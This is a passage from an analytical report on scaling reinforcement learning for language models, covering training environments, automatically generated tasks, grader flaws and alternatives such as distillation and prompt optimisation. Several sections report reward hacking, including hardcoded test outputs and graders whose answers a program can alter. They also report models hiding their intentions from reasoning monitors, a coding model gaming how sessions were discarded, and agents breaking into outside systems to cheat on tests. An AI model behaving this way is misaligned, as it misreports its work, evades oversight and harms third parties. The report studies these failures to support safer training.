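|---|---|---|
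| Environments | 0.41 | 5.4 times |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 14 times |
| Rollouts per task | 0.11 | about 550 times |

The order was the same in all 21 combinations of model, algorithm and type of work tested. When there were few environments, adding tasks barely helped. Outside mathematics, adding a new repository, application or website helped more (α = 0.44) than changing the tools or rules around an existing one (α = 0.28). Adding new content within the same repository and setup helped least (α = 0.07).

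They also calculated that a laboratory with ten times as much computation should use about 2.2 times as many environments, 1.9 times as many tasks, 1.3 times as many rollouts per task and a model 1.8 times as large. At a scale they had not used for fitting, this allocation was up to 1.7 times as efficient as the common practice of mainly adding rollouts.

He and colleagues are more confident in the order of the exponents than in their exact values, and they used small models. Even so, their result changes how to interpret the other curves. Khatri and colleagues repeated a fixed set of problems, which is close to the least productive use of compute in this table. OpenAI has not said how many new tasks it added as it scaled up o1 and o3. If it added few, Ord's slope partly reflects a shortage of environments. Adding environments also has diminishing returns, since each halving of the error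 takes more than five times as many environments, but the returns diminish much more slowly.

### Whether the cheap gains have ended

Ord's forecast depends on how much laboratories already spend on reinforcement learning compared with pretraining. Few have published enough to say.

| Model | RL compute as a share of pretraining compute | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (January 2025) | 3.75% | Khatri and colleagues |
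| Grok 4 (July 2025) | about 100% | xAI's chart, as read by Ord |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (2026) | about 0.7% | calculated from *MiMo-V2.6* |

The last figure is approximate. Xiaomi's RL updates processed about 0.3% as many tokens as pretraining did and accounted for 43.5% of the RL compute, with rollouts and grading using the rest. If each token took the same compute to train on in both stages, the whole RL stage used about 0.7% as much compute as pretraining. Long rollouts take more compute per token, so the true share could be higher.

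Xiaomi was still getting cheap gains from reinforcement learning a year after Ord's essay. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that reinforcement learning raised the larger model's score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-development tasks, from 58.4 to 72.6 for $2.6 million. The smaller model rose from 48.7 to 65.7 for $0.9 million, ending well above the larger model's starting score. Another tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute for the larger model would add only about 6% to the combined cost of pretraining and reinforcement learning. However, Xiaomi might not find enough good tasks to use the extra compute well. Answers also became longer as scores rose, as Ord would expect.

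Ord's forecast was mainly about the leading laboratories, where the evidence is much thinner. METR's time horizon kept rising steeply after GPT-5, showing no sign of a general slowdown in the months after his essay. But Ord had allowed for one more jump from reinforcement learning, and larger base models or longer reasoning could account for much of the rise. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have not published the ratios that would show whether they had reached the expensive part of the cost table.

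If they have, their RL compute can no longer grow much faster than their total computing budget. RL compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3, in well under a year, whereas a budget that doubles every year takes more than three years to grow that much. Ord's arithmetic holds whatever the true slope is. This limit on growth makes better environments more valuable, because they can raise the return on the compute a laboratory already has.

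## Whether environments can be generated automatically and graded reliably

More computation helps only if a laboratory has enough good tasks to use it on, and the people Barber and Denain interviewed struggled to produce more tasks without losing quality. They cared most that a model should get a high score only by doing the task. A founder said checking a grader for reward hacking takes "many many iterations". Tasks that no model solves also need checking, because they may be impossible. One founder would accept such a task only if a person had solved it without seeing the answer.

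Language models can now produce thousands of tasks, but it is harder to verify that the tasks are possible and that their graders reward the right thing.

### From a forum question to a training task

*SETA* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic pipeline that uses Claude Opus 4.6 to build terminal tasks, which an agent completes by typing commands. One task began as a question on the programming forum Stack Overflow from a Java beginner who wanted to convert a line of text into a date.

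1. **Proposing the task.** A model read the question, its accepted answer and three linked questions, then drafted something larger. A Java program is supposed to count events by month, but it crashes when it reads the dates, and fixing the crash may still leave the monthly counts wrong. (One of the linked questions was about Java counting January as month 0.)
2. **Building the files.** A second model turns the draft into a container, with the broken program, its data and an instruction for the agent.
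3. **Writing the grader.** The same model writes a set of tests and a reference solution.
4. **Checking that it can be solved.** The pipeline runs the tests twice. If nobody has touched the files, every test must fail. After the reference solution has run, every test must pass.
5. **Auditing the failures.** Models then attempt the task. If every attempt fails, another model reads the instruction, the tests and the logs, and decides whether the task is hard or badly made.

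The audit is necessary because one model wrote both the solution and the tests. Both may depend on something the instruction never mentions, such as a particular file name. The task then passes the fourth step, but an agent that follows the instruction exactly will fail. The audit found 94 flawed tasks, around 2%. The true share is probably higher, since the audit covered only tasks that every attempt had failed. A test loose enough to accept wrong answers would make a task look easy, so the audit would not cover it.

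The finished collection has 4,567 environments, including 1,312 that the pipeline made by modifying others. The pipeline simplified tasks that were too hard for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, which raised the model's median share of tests passed from 6% to 38%. Making easy tasks harder worked less well. The median fell from 83% to 69%, and only 60% of the modified tasks became harder for the model.

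### Yield, cost and gains

*Endless Terminals* (Gandhi, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that generates tasks without source material. The pipeline picks a category, a level of complexity and a scenario at random, and a model invents a task to fit. The model has up to three rounds to repair a container that does not work. OpenAI's o3 then attempts each task 16 times, and the pipeline keeps the task if at least one attempt succeeds.

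About half of the candidates fail this last filter, which leaves 3,255 tasks. So o3 must have made roughly 100,000 attempts, or 32 for each surviving task. Neither paper reports what its pipeline cost. At 10 cents to $1 per attempt, the range Greenblatt assumed for long rollouts, the filter would cost $3 to $32 per surviving task. Writing the tasks and building the containers would add to this, but the total should still be far below the hundreds of dollars that laboratories pay for a task made by people.

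The low price partly reflects the tasks' limited value. The filter removes every task o3 cannot solve, and o3 solved about half of the remaining tasks on all 16 attempts. If o3 itself were being trained, only about a quarter of the candidate tasks that reached the filter would give it both successes and failures to learn from. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say their tasks resemble competitive programming more than the vague requests people make in practice.

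The table shows how models trained on each collection did on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark that people wrote and checked.

| Collection | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless Terminals | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| Endless Terminals | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 2.2% | 3.4% |
| Endless Terminals | Qwen3, 8 billion, after imitation training | 1.1% | 6.7% |
| SETA | Qwen3, 8 billion | 3.1% | 10.7% |
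| SETA | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40% | 43% |

The benchmark has 89 tasks, so the third row shows a rise from about one solved task to about six. Gains on generated tasks were much larger. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 10.7% to 53.3% on new tasks from the same pipeline, which suggests that generated tasks are easier or narrower than tasks written by people. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the only strong model in the table, gained three points, which is close to the stated uncertainty of 2.5 points.

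The SETA results come from only 560 of the 4,567 environments, because the team lacked the computing power to use more. The team also gave partial credit for each test passed, which raised the share of tasks with useful differences between attempts from 49% to 86%. At 8 billion parameters, generated environments had not yet overtaken imitation, since another model of that size reached 13% by imitating more than 254,000 attempts by a stronger model.

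### Making old tasks harder

By September 2026 there was better evidence from larger models. *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (Fan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese company Tencent, began with 47,678 public terminal environments and kept 127, about one in 375. To be kept, an environment had to include a working solution, pass a quality review, and be hard enough that Claude Opus 5 succeeded in at most four of eight attempts and took at least 30 turns on average. The paper does not separate faulty environments from those that were merely too easy. Either way, most of the public supply would be of little use for training a leading model.

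The team generated more seed environments, bringing the total to 500, and then had models make each one harder over up to 15 generations. One model writes out the sequence of situations and skills a task requires. It then lengthens the sequence, replaces a situation with a less familiar one, or changes the task to require a rarer skill. Another model reviews the plan, and a third edits the files. Each new version must pass the two tests used in SETA and a quality review.

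During training, the model moves on from an environment once it succeeds in at least seven of eight attempts. Qwen models with 27 and 35 billion parameters gained 14.4 and 18.0 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, reaching 71.5% and 64.9%. With a rival method, which builds new tasks around the model's own failures, they reached 62.9% and 55.1%. The team tested a checkpoint every ten updates and reported the best, so all four scores are somewhat inflated, but the comparison between methods is reasonably fair.

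Fan and colleagues found that a model could still learn something from the harder versions after it had learned the originals by imitation. One good environment could therefore supply useful tasks for several rounds of training instead of being used up after one.

After enough generations, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. This could mean that models can now write tasks too hard for the best models, or that some of the tasks had become unfair. The reference solution still worked, but SETA's audit showed that a working solution does not prove that the instruction contains everything an agent needs. Fan and colleagues had a quality review to catch such problems. To help develop it, human reviewers inspected the accepted environments and turned each problem the review had missed into a new rule, until they found no more.

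The experiment also used a strong model to build tasks for weaker ones. The team plans to report results in which one model both builds the environments and learns from them. That would be a closer test of what a leading laboratory needs, since such a laboratory has no stronger model to build the environments.

### Existing code and simulated worlds

A developer can create a task by breaking something that works instead of inventing one from scratch. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* (Jiaxin Zhang, 2026) surveys the main methods. SWE-smith installs a real code repository and changes the code until a previously passing test fails, which can produce hundreds of bugs per repository. R2E-Gym starts from small bugs that programmers have already fixed, much as Xiaomi's team does.

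The repository's own tests can serve as the grader, which avoids the weakness in SETA, where one model writes both the solution and the tests. But the method depends on there being a suitable repository with good tests, so it is of little use for tasks such as expense reports or customer service. Models also sometimes cheat by looking up the published solution or reading later versions of the code, according to people Barber and Denain interviewed.

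At the other extreme, a language model can play the part of the environment. It reads the agent's action and writes what would have happened, so nobody has to build the software. In GenEnv, the simulating model learns along with the agent and earns a reward of

exp(−β × (p − 0.5)²)

where p is the agent's success rate and β determines how quickly the reward falls as p moves away from one half. The simulator therefore learns to set tasks that the agent solves about half the time. Its weakness is consistency. A simulated shop might cancel an order and then, twenty turns later, report that the order is on its way.

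Many developers use something in between, a real database with functions for reading and changing it, as DeepSeek did for its trip-planning tasks. The database records what has happened, and the grader can compare its final state with the correct one. Models can build these environments easily. According to the survey, more than 85% of the environments built by *Agent World Model*'s pipeline ran on the first attempt.

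The survey does not compare these methods at equal cost. For programming, converting repositories looks safest because people wrote the tests for their own use. For office work, database environments are more promising than pure simulation, though they cover only tasks whose results a database can record.

### Greenblatt's estimate

In his 2025 essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimated when AI systems could build high-quality environments mostly alone, with people only making suggestions. He guessed that human engineers need a few days to build a new class of environments, so a model would have to complete tasks of at least 24 hours with 80% reliability. He expected this in "maybe like 3 years", or around 2028. He thought AI systems would help people build environments well before then, with their contribution growing gradually.

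METR's measurements cannot yet show whether a model has reached this level. METR puts the task length at which Claude Mythos Preview succeeds half the time at 16 hours or more, but the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time is shorter.

The new pipelines are more direct evidence. Once people had designed them, they produced thousands of working terminal environments with little or no human labour per task. This happened sooner than Greenblatt's three-year forecast would suggest, but he meant something harder, which was designing a new class of environment, such as a realistic accounting department, from a few suggestions. None of the pipelines did that. They made more environments of a kind people already knew how to build and check.

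The 80% threshold may also be stricter than necessary, because *Endless Terminals* discards half of its candidates and still ends up with thousands of tasks. A developer can use an unreliable builder if a check that is easy to run catches its mistakes, and how well that check works then matters more than the length of task a model can complete.

### How graders fail

If a model is asked to write a sorting program and the tests try only three lists, a program that recognises those lists and prints stored answers gets full marks. *Investigating reward hacking*, by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes the group's collection of about 750 coding problems, which contains 26 kinds of flaws like this in testing. In one kind, the grader calculates the expected answers from the same data it gives the program, so the program can change those answers by altering the data.

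Small errors in a grader matter most on hard tasks. If a model solves a task in 2% of attempts and the grader wrongly passes 2% of the failures, about half of the rewarded attempts are failures. If the model solves the task half the time, only about 2% of the rewarded attempts are failures with the same grader. So as developers move to harder tasks, they need more accurate graders to keep the training signal as clean as before.

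GRPO makes this worse. If one attempt in a group of 64 succeeds by using a shortcut and the other 63 fail without it, the successful attempt gets an advantage of about +7.9. That is about twice what each successful attempt would get if four had succeeded. A shortcut that the model would otherwise use once in a thousand attempts can become common this way.

Stronger models find more flaws because they can work out from a few files how a grader operates, keep trying for hundreds of turns and combine several steps into one exploit. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that exploits have become more sophisticated, but that the evidence is mixed on whether stronger models also cheat more often. In tests by the coding company Cursor, stronger models generally did cheat more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. The pattern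 was the same on the ImpossibleBench benchmark, except among Claude models. On another benchmark, SpecBench, stronger models cheated less.

Training with a flawed grader does not always teach a model to cheat. EleutherAI trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on its exploitable problems. Unless the instructions asked them to exploit the graders, the models learned to do so very slowly, if at all. The team then taught larger models 13 kinds of exploit by imitation and tested them on 13 others. When the instructions did not mention exploits, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS model with 20 billion parameters used them in about 25% of cases, compared with under 5% for Qwen3 with 32 billion. A model's training before reinforcement learning evidently affects how readily it cheats.

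### Measured rates of reward hacking

In 2025, OpenAI's o3 hacked one AI research task in every run that METR generated. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) also reports that reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, the set containing that task, as on HCAST, a broader set of software tasks. Models could see the whole scoring program on RE-Bench, which may explain the difference, and its tasks may also have been harder. Telling the model not to cheat did little to help. Rogero reproduces a METR table in which o3's rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original instruction, 80% with "Please do not cheat" and 95% with a request to use only methods that the designer probably intended.

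The next table adds other results, mostly from Rogero's review. These results are not directly comparable because some count attempts and others count only successes.

| Model and setting | Measure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| o3, one RE-Bench task (2025) | Runs with reward hacking | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version of the MirrorCode benchmark (2026) | Attempts in which it tried to hack | about 80% |
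| Claude Opus 4.8, SWE-bench Pro (2026) | Successes that retrieved a known solution | 63% |
| Largest K2 model, Terminal-Bench 2.1 (2026) | Successes that a reviewing model classed as hacking | 4.8% |
| Coding agents in sessions with real users (2026) | Transcripts with severe misreporting or evasion of checks | nearly 2% |

The highest rates come from settings with an unusually tempting flaw, so they overstate how often models cheat in general. One rate comes from coding sessions with real users, so cheating also happens outside tests. None of the rates was measured during training, where cheating would do the most harm to the model, and laboratories rarely publish those figures. Barber and Denain wrote that models had become less prone to reward hacking over the previous year, though making environments robust against it was still a top priority for the people building them.

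Cheating has also begun to make progress harder to measure. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives the model a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Discarding those attempts gives 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Time horizons have recently doubled every 89 days, and at that rate the gap between the lowest and highest figures equals about 13 months of progress. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

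Developers can partly prevent reward hacking by hiding the tests, blocking access to published solutions and having another model review successful attempts. They can also monitor the model's written reasoning, which often describes a planned exploit openly. But Rogero cites OpenAI research in which models penalised for such thoughts during training kept hacking and hid their intentions. METR warns that if future models show much less bad behaviour, they may only have become better at avoiding detection.

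Another reason to fix graders before training is Anthropic's finding that a model that learned to hack its environments also became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage safety research. One remedy, inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that exploiting the grader is allowed, so that it does not learn to break rules in general. This reduces the side effects, but the model still practices the exploit and learns less of the intended skill.

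### When no test can settle the answer

A test can show that a program runs, but not that it is well designed. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the same tests even though some make better engineering decisions. For a report or a set of slides, there may be no decisive test. Developers then use a model to grade the work, with or without a rubric (a list of criteria).

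Customer service tasks can combine the two kinds of grading. When a customer wants to return an item, a program can check that the refund in the database is correct, and a judge can assess whether the agent explained the return policy properly. Some systems give credit for the explanation only if the refund is correct, so a model can't earn marks for a pleasant conversation alone. A simulated customer can also behave unreasonably and spoil a good attempt, so a system called AutoForge excludes such attempts from training.

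Training on a judge's scores can work, as it did for the K2 copy that specialised in knowledge work. But hidden biases in those scores can also shape a model in ways nobody intended. According to Rogero, OpenAI built a judge to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and it happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so the trained models mentioned them more. OpenAI then trained further models on those answers, which spread the habit.

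A preference for confident wording or for reports that look thorough would be harder to notice than goblins. According to Jiaxin Zhang, R2E-Gym's developers found that a judge that reads an attempt without running the code can respond to the agent's style of reasoning instead of the quality of its fix. Developers of another system, ARE, had to repair their grader after a model learned to exploit it during reinforcement learning.

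Evidence about judges is therefore much weaker than evidence about tests. To know how far to trust a judge, a developer would need to compare its scores with those of experts, and repeat the comparison as training continues, because the model may learn to exploit mistakes that were rare at the start. Experts' time is expensive, so these checks bring back some of the cost that automatic grading was supposed to remove. An interviewee told Barber and Denain that one way around the problem is to train by imitation when good examples are easier to obtain than a reliable grader.

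### The cost of containment

A model that looks for shortcuts may also look for them outside its environment. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests. Rogero reports that OpenAI had earlier discovered its models misusing an internal system, fixed the flaws it found and continued training. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had acted outside their test settings during security evaluations.

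Both companies then paused part of their reinforcement learning. OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks. Its *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says that it also delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says that the company paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models.

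Two weeks of the $19 billion projected for OpenAI's research and development computing in 2026 would be worth about $730 million. The actual loss was probably much smaller, because the pause covered only some of the training and the chips could do other work. Even so, a few such pauses could cost a leading laboratory as much as a large share of its budget for environments.

The permanent burden of containing and monitoring agents may be greater. Laboratories run millions of isolated workspaces, and each needs limits on what an agent can reach and a way to detect when the agent gets past them. Tighter limits can also make an environment less useful, since much real work requires the internet, shared files and other people's systems. Generating tasks automatically makes them cheaper to create but does not reduce this burden, which grows with the number of rollouts and the model's abilities.

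## What could replace purpose-built environments

A rival method might do without the environment, the grader or both, or it might keep both and only save people the work of building simulations. The table shows which of these each of five candidates would do. Several of them might serve the goal of continual learning.

| Method | Where the model acts | What tells it how it did |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment learning: training on real users' sessions | Real work | A score inferred from users' behaviour |
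| On-policy distillation: a stronger model corrects a weaker one token by token | The usual environments, if the model is an agent | The stronger model, which usually learned from scores |
| Self-distillation: a model corrects its own attempt after seeing feedback | The usual environments | Written feedback or a successful attempt |
| Written reflection: a model improves its instructions and keeps its weights | The usual environments | A score and written feedback |
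| Larger pretraining | Nowhere | The next token of existing text |

### Learning from real users

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trains its coding model Composer partly on its users' sessions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, dated March 2026 by Daily Dose of Data Science), the company's account of the method, explains that it is easy to simulate the computer on which Composer runs its commands but hard to simulate the person giving the instructions. Training on real sessions avoids the need to simulate that person.

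Cursor releases a version of the model and records how users respond to its work. It converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards, updates the weights, and checks that the new version is not worse. The cycle takes about five hours. Xiaomi's reinforcement learning for MiMo-V2.6 ran at almost the same pace, with roughly 3 billion tokens of rollouts per update. A popular product may therefore supply experience about as fast as a large collection of simulations.

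Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by giving different users different versions. With the new version, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and responses came 10.3% faster. Unlike most of the rival methods, this one has results from a commercial model in heavy use. But Cursor gives no margins of error, and it did not compare the new version with one that had received the same amount of extra training in simulations. The test suggests that training on real sessions helps when added to simulated training, but it cannot show that it could replace simulated training.

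Training on real use still relies on a reward, so reward hacking remains a problem. Cursor at first discarded sessions in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded sessions carried no penalty. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use because users complain when their work doesn't get done. The second case doesn't support this well, because Cursor noticed the problem by monitoring how often Composer edited code.

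A model learning from real work also has less chance to practise, because each user request normally happens only once. Composer's users usually respond within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent, though clearer, as agents take on longer tasks. The method also needs many users to supply billions of tokens every five hours. Cursor is exploring versions tailored to particular organisations, but a biologist with one laboratory's slides will not produce that much data.

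Cursor still trains Composer mainly in simulated coding environments. Federico Cassano of Cursor says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the environments must resemble a user's computer as closely as possible, partly because the model can sometimes tell when its environment is simulated.

### A teacher for every token

On-policy distillation replaces the single score for a whole rollout with a judgement on every token. A stronger model, the teacher, assesses what a weaker model, the student, has written. The student attempts the task itself. The teacher then reads the attempt and calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token at that point. In Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, each token gets its own advantage:

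advantage = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher would have given it 5%, the advantage is about −2.3, and the update makes that token less likely. If the student gave it 20% and the teacher 60%, the advantage is about +1.1, and the update makes it more likely. Because the student learns from its own attempts, it gets help with mistakes that a strong teacher would never make. Ordinary imitation of the teacher's attempts gives the student no practice at recovering from those mistakes.

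On-policy distillation can take far less compute than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab cites results from Alibaba's Qwen team in which reinforcement learning raised a model's score on AIME 2024 from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours. Starting from the same model, on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800 GPU-hours.

Those 1,800 hours do not include the teacher's own training. In a more direct comparison, Thinking Machines Lab trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with reinforcement learning, then used it to teach a fresh copy of its own base model. The copy caught up in fewer than 10 updates, compared with 70 for the original run, and used 50 to 100 times less computation. If the reinforcement learning used 100 units of computation, the distillation added 1 or 2, for a total of 101 or 102. Distillation therefore saves computation only when the lab teaches a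 second student or reuses the skill in a later model. The lab attributes the difference to reinforcement learning using most of its computation to search for a good strategy, which matches what Sheng and colleagues concluded from replaying saved rollouts.

An agent that learns from teacher models still needs an environment to run its commands, but it doesn't need a grader. In *Motif 3* (2026), the developers turned grading off during this stage and ran one attempt per task, since they no longer had to compare attempts within a group. However, they had already trained six of the teachers with GRPO. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve teachers that learned from checkable rewards, and argues that adding the reward again would be largely redundant because the teachers' preferences already reflect it.

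On-policy distillation is well established in large models, usually to combine specialists. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes more than ten specialist models, trained by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which then teach a single student. Distillation replaces reinforcement learning only in the final step, though Kili Technology's *Data Story* (2026) summarises the process as replacing reinforcement learning with distillation. DeepSeek still runs a platform that manages hundreds of thousands of isolated workspaces at once.

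In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared ways of combining skills in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained separate specialists in mathematics, following instructions and software engineering, then measured how much of the specialists' advantage a single model could gain. Distillation from all three gave it 94%, compared with 88% for reinforcement learning on the three subjects together and 82% for imitating the specialists' saved answers. Distillation probably used more training in total, because the specialists had to be trained first. With distillation, the 309-billion-parameter MiMo-V2-Flash's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 67.8 to 73.4, just below its teacher's 74.2.

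Results vary with how strongly each teacher influences the student. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) found that students with several teachers did no better than a student taught by the best single specialist. Feedback on following instructions varied much more than feedback on mathematics and dominated the updates, so the students gained little of the mathematics specialist's advantage. The paper proposes scaling down the stronger signal. Long tasks may be another weakness. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found the token-by-token signal surprisingly brittle on them, according to a summary in *On Policy Distillation* (2026).

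A student model can do slightly better than its teachers, as MiMo-V2-Flash did by 1.8 points on one mathematics competition, but large gains beyond them need another source of information. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) reports that Xiaomi added outcome scores to the distillation of MiMo-V2.5 so that no single teacher would limit the student. For some open-ended tasks without a reliable score, *MiMo-V2.6* instead describes training teachers to imitate synthetic demonstrations. This removes the need for a grader, but someone still has to decide which demonstrations are good enough to copy.

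A developer that trails the leaders can use another company's model as a teacher if it can access that model's token probabilities, but the leaders still have to train their own teacher models.

### Learning from an error message

When a program crashes, the error message often gives the line and the cause. GRPO reduces that information to a score of 0. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) uses the message itself, with the same model acting as both student and teacher.

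In one of their examples, the model has to write a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. Its answer includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The model then reads its answer again with the feedback in its prompt and recalculates the probability of each token. Tokens that now seem like mistakes become less likely:

advantage = log(probability with feedback) − log(probability without feedback)

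The update trains the model to make the better choice without the feedback. The method adds little computation because the model doesn't have to write a new answer.

On programming problems from LiveCodeBench, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 48.8% with this method and 41.2% with an improved version of GRPO. The method matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. When the environment returned only a score, the method used successful attempts as feedback on failed ones. Average accuracy in science and tool use was then 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. GRPO still scored higher on biology questions with both models tested.

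Written feedback can help most when a model never succeeds. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, but a failed attempt can still produce a useful error message. Hübotter and colleagues also tried the method on problems that the original model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts. When trained on each problem separately, the model needed about a third as many attempts to find a solution as it did when it kept trying without training. Better feedback could therefore allow training on some tasks that would otherwise be too hard.

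*Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) extends the idea to agents. After an agent acts, a copy of the model receives the result and reassesses the action. The agent can learn from failed actions, but it must carry them out first, so it still needs an environment.

*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that common forms of self-distillation can settle on a worse strategy even if the model performs better with feedback than without it. The paper proposes a different training objective to prevent this. Hübotter and colleagues mainly tested models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They found larger gains in larger models, but it is uncertain whether the advantage over GRPO would hold in a leading model working on day-long tasks.

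### Lessons in the prompt

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) improves a model's instructions without changing its weights. It tries a prompt on a few tasks, then a language model reads the attempts, scores and error messages, diagnoses what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt does better on those tasks, GEPA keeps it and tests it on a larger set. GEPA also keeps any prompt that does best on at least one task, to avoid committing too early to one approach.

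One prompt, for a system that answers questions by searching twice, originally contained only an instruction to produce a search query. GEPA rewrote it to specify that the second search should look for what the first one missed. For example, if the first result gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the whole region, the model should search for the region.

The team compared GEPA with GRPO on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts per benchmark, and GEPA had about 1,800 to 7,100.

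| Benchmark | Original model | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several searches) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (checking claims against sources) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (delegating work without revealing private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |

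GEPA gained most where a few written rules could improve how the system searched. GRPO did better on the hardest mathematics. GRPO raised the HotpotQA score by only one point in 24,000 rollouts, so that comparison may reflect a poor reinforcement-learning run as much as the value of prompts. Agrawal and colleagues report similar results when GRPO updated all the weights instead of a small added set.

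Agrawal later co-wrote *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026), which concludes more cautiously that changing the prompt alone typically cannot match the gains from changing the weights. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026), GEPA improved an 8-billion-parameter model's play at noughts and crosses, but the number of different games the model played in 200 matches against one opponent fell from 96 to 6. The paper similarly concludes that the model would need weight updates to close the remaining gap in skill.

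One advantage of written lessons over weights is that they can be used with another model. Prompts that GEPA developed with the Qwen model raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini by 9 points, compared with 12 points for prompts developed directly for GPT-4.1 Mini. GEPA can therefore help with commercial models whose weights customers cannot change, though these tests did not compare it with reinforcement learning on the same models.

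GEPA could reduce the number of attempts at each task, but it still needs a score and someone to provide the tasks. The same is true of SkillOpt, a related method that edits a document of instructions for a model. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) explains that SkillOpt accepts an edit only if it raises the score on a separate set of tasks.

### Learning without forgetting

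A model that learns continually must keep its old skills as it gains new ones and remain able to learn more. To meet Patel's standard, it would have to do this from a colleague's explanations or a modest amount of its own experience. He compares the problem to learning from examples in a prompt, which developers have been improving since GPT-3. On that view, continual learning will also improve gradually rather than be solved on a particular date.

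Cursor's frequent updates are a well-documented example of the partial progress that Patel expected in 2026. Its model improves after release, but it learns from many people's pooled sessions instead of learning one person's job.

Further training can easily make a model lose skills it already had. Thinking Machines Lab trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on the company's internal documents and tested how well it answered questions about the company and followed instructions.

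| Stage | Questions about the company | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18% | 85% |
| After training on company documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents and 30% general chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70/30 model after on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

In the last step, the team used the original model as the teacher on general prompts. This restored most of what the model had forgotten without erasing what it had learned about the company, and it required no simulated office or grader. A company could alternate in this way between teaching a model new facts and restoring its old skills. But the experiment added knowledge from documents, which is easier than learning to do a job, and the final model still got most of the questions about the company wrong.

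Reinforcement learning can also make a model worse at learning. Tiwari and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and then on checking claims against several sources. Accuracy on the second task fell to about zero within 40 updates and stayed there for the rest of the 400-update test. When the model was trained on physics first, it still reached 19.9% on the same task, so total collapse may not be typical.

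The proposed remedy combines GEPA with reinforcement learning. GEPA repeatedly improves a set of prompts, and the model practises with all of them while reinforcement learning updates its weights. Lessons about a particular task can stay in the prompts, so the weights do not have to change as much. In another test, the task changed every 200 updates, from checking claims to predicting the output of code and then to physics. During the second stage, ordinary reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 18.5% to 21.1% at best, while the combined method reached 39.8%.

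Both methods in that test relied on prepared tasks with scores. The experiment shows a better way to learn from a sequence of environments. Training a model on tasks that arise in real work would still require some way to judge whether it had succeeded.

Millidge suggested to Patel that agents might do different jobs and send what they learn back to a central model, which would distil it in batches. Developers already do something similar when they distil several specialist models into one, but those specialists learn in training environments. If they could learn in workplaces instead, developers would already have much of the technique needed to combine their skills.

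### Putting rollouts into the next model's training text

A larger base model can gain some abilities from pretraining alone that a smaller one would have to learn in environments. But environments can also produce records of work, which are useful for pretraining and which Reed found to be rare outside programming.

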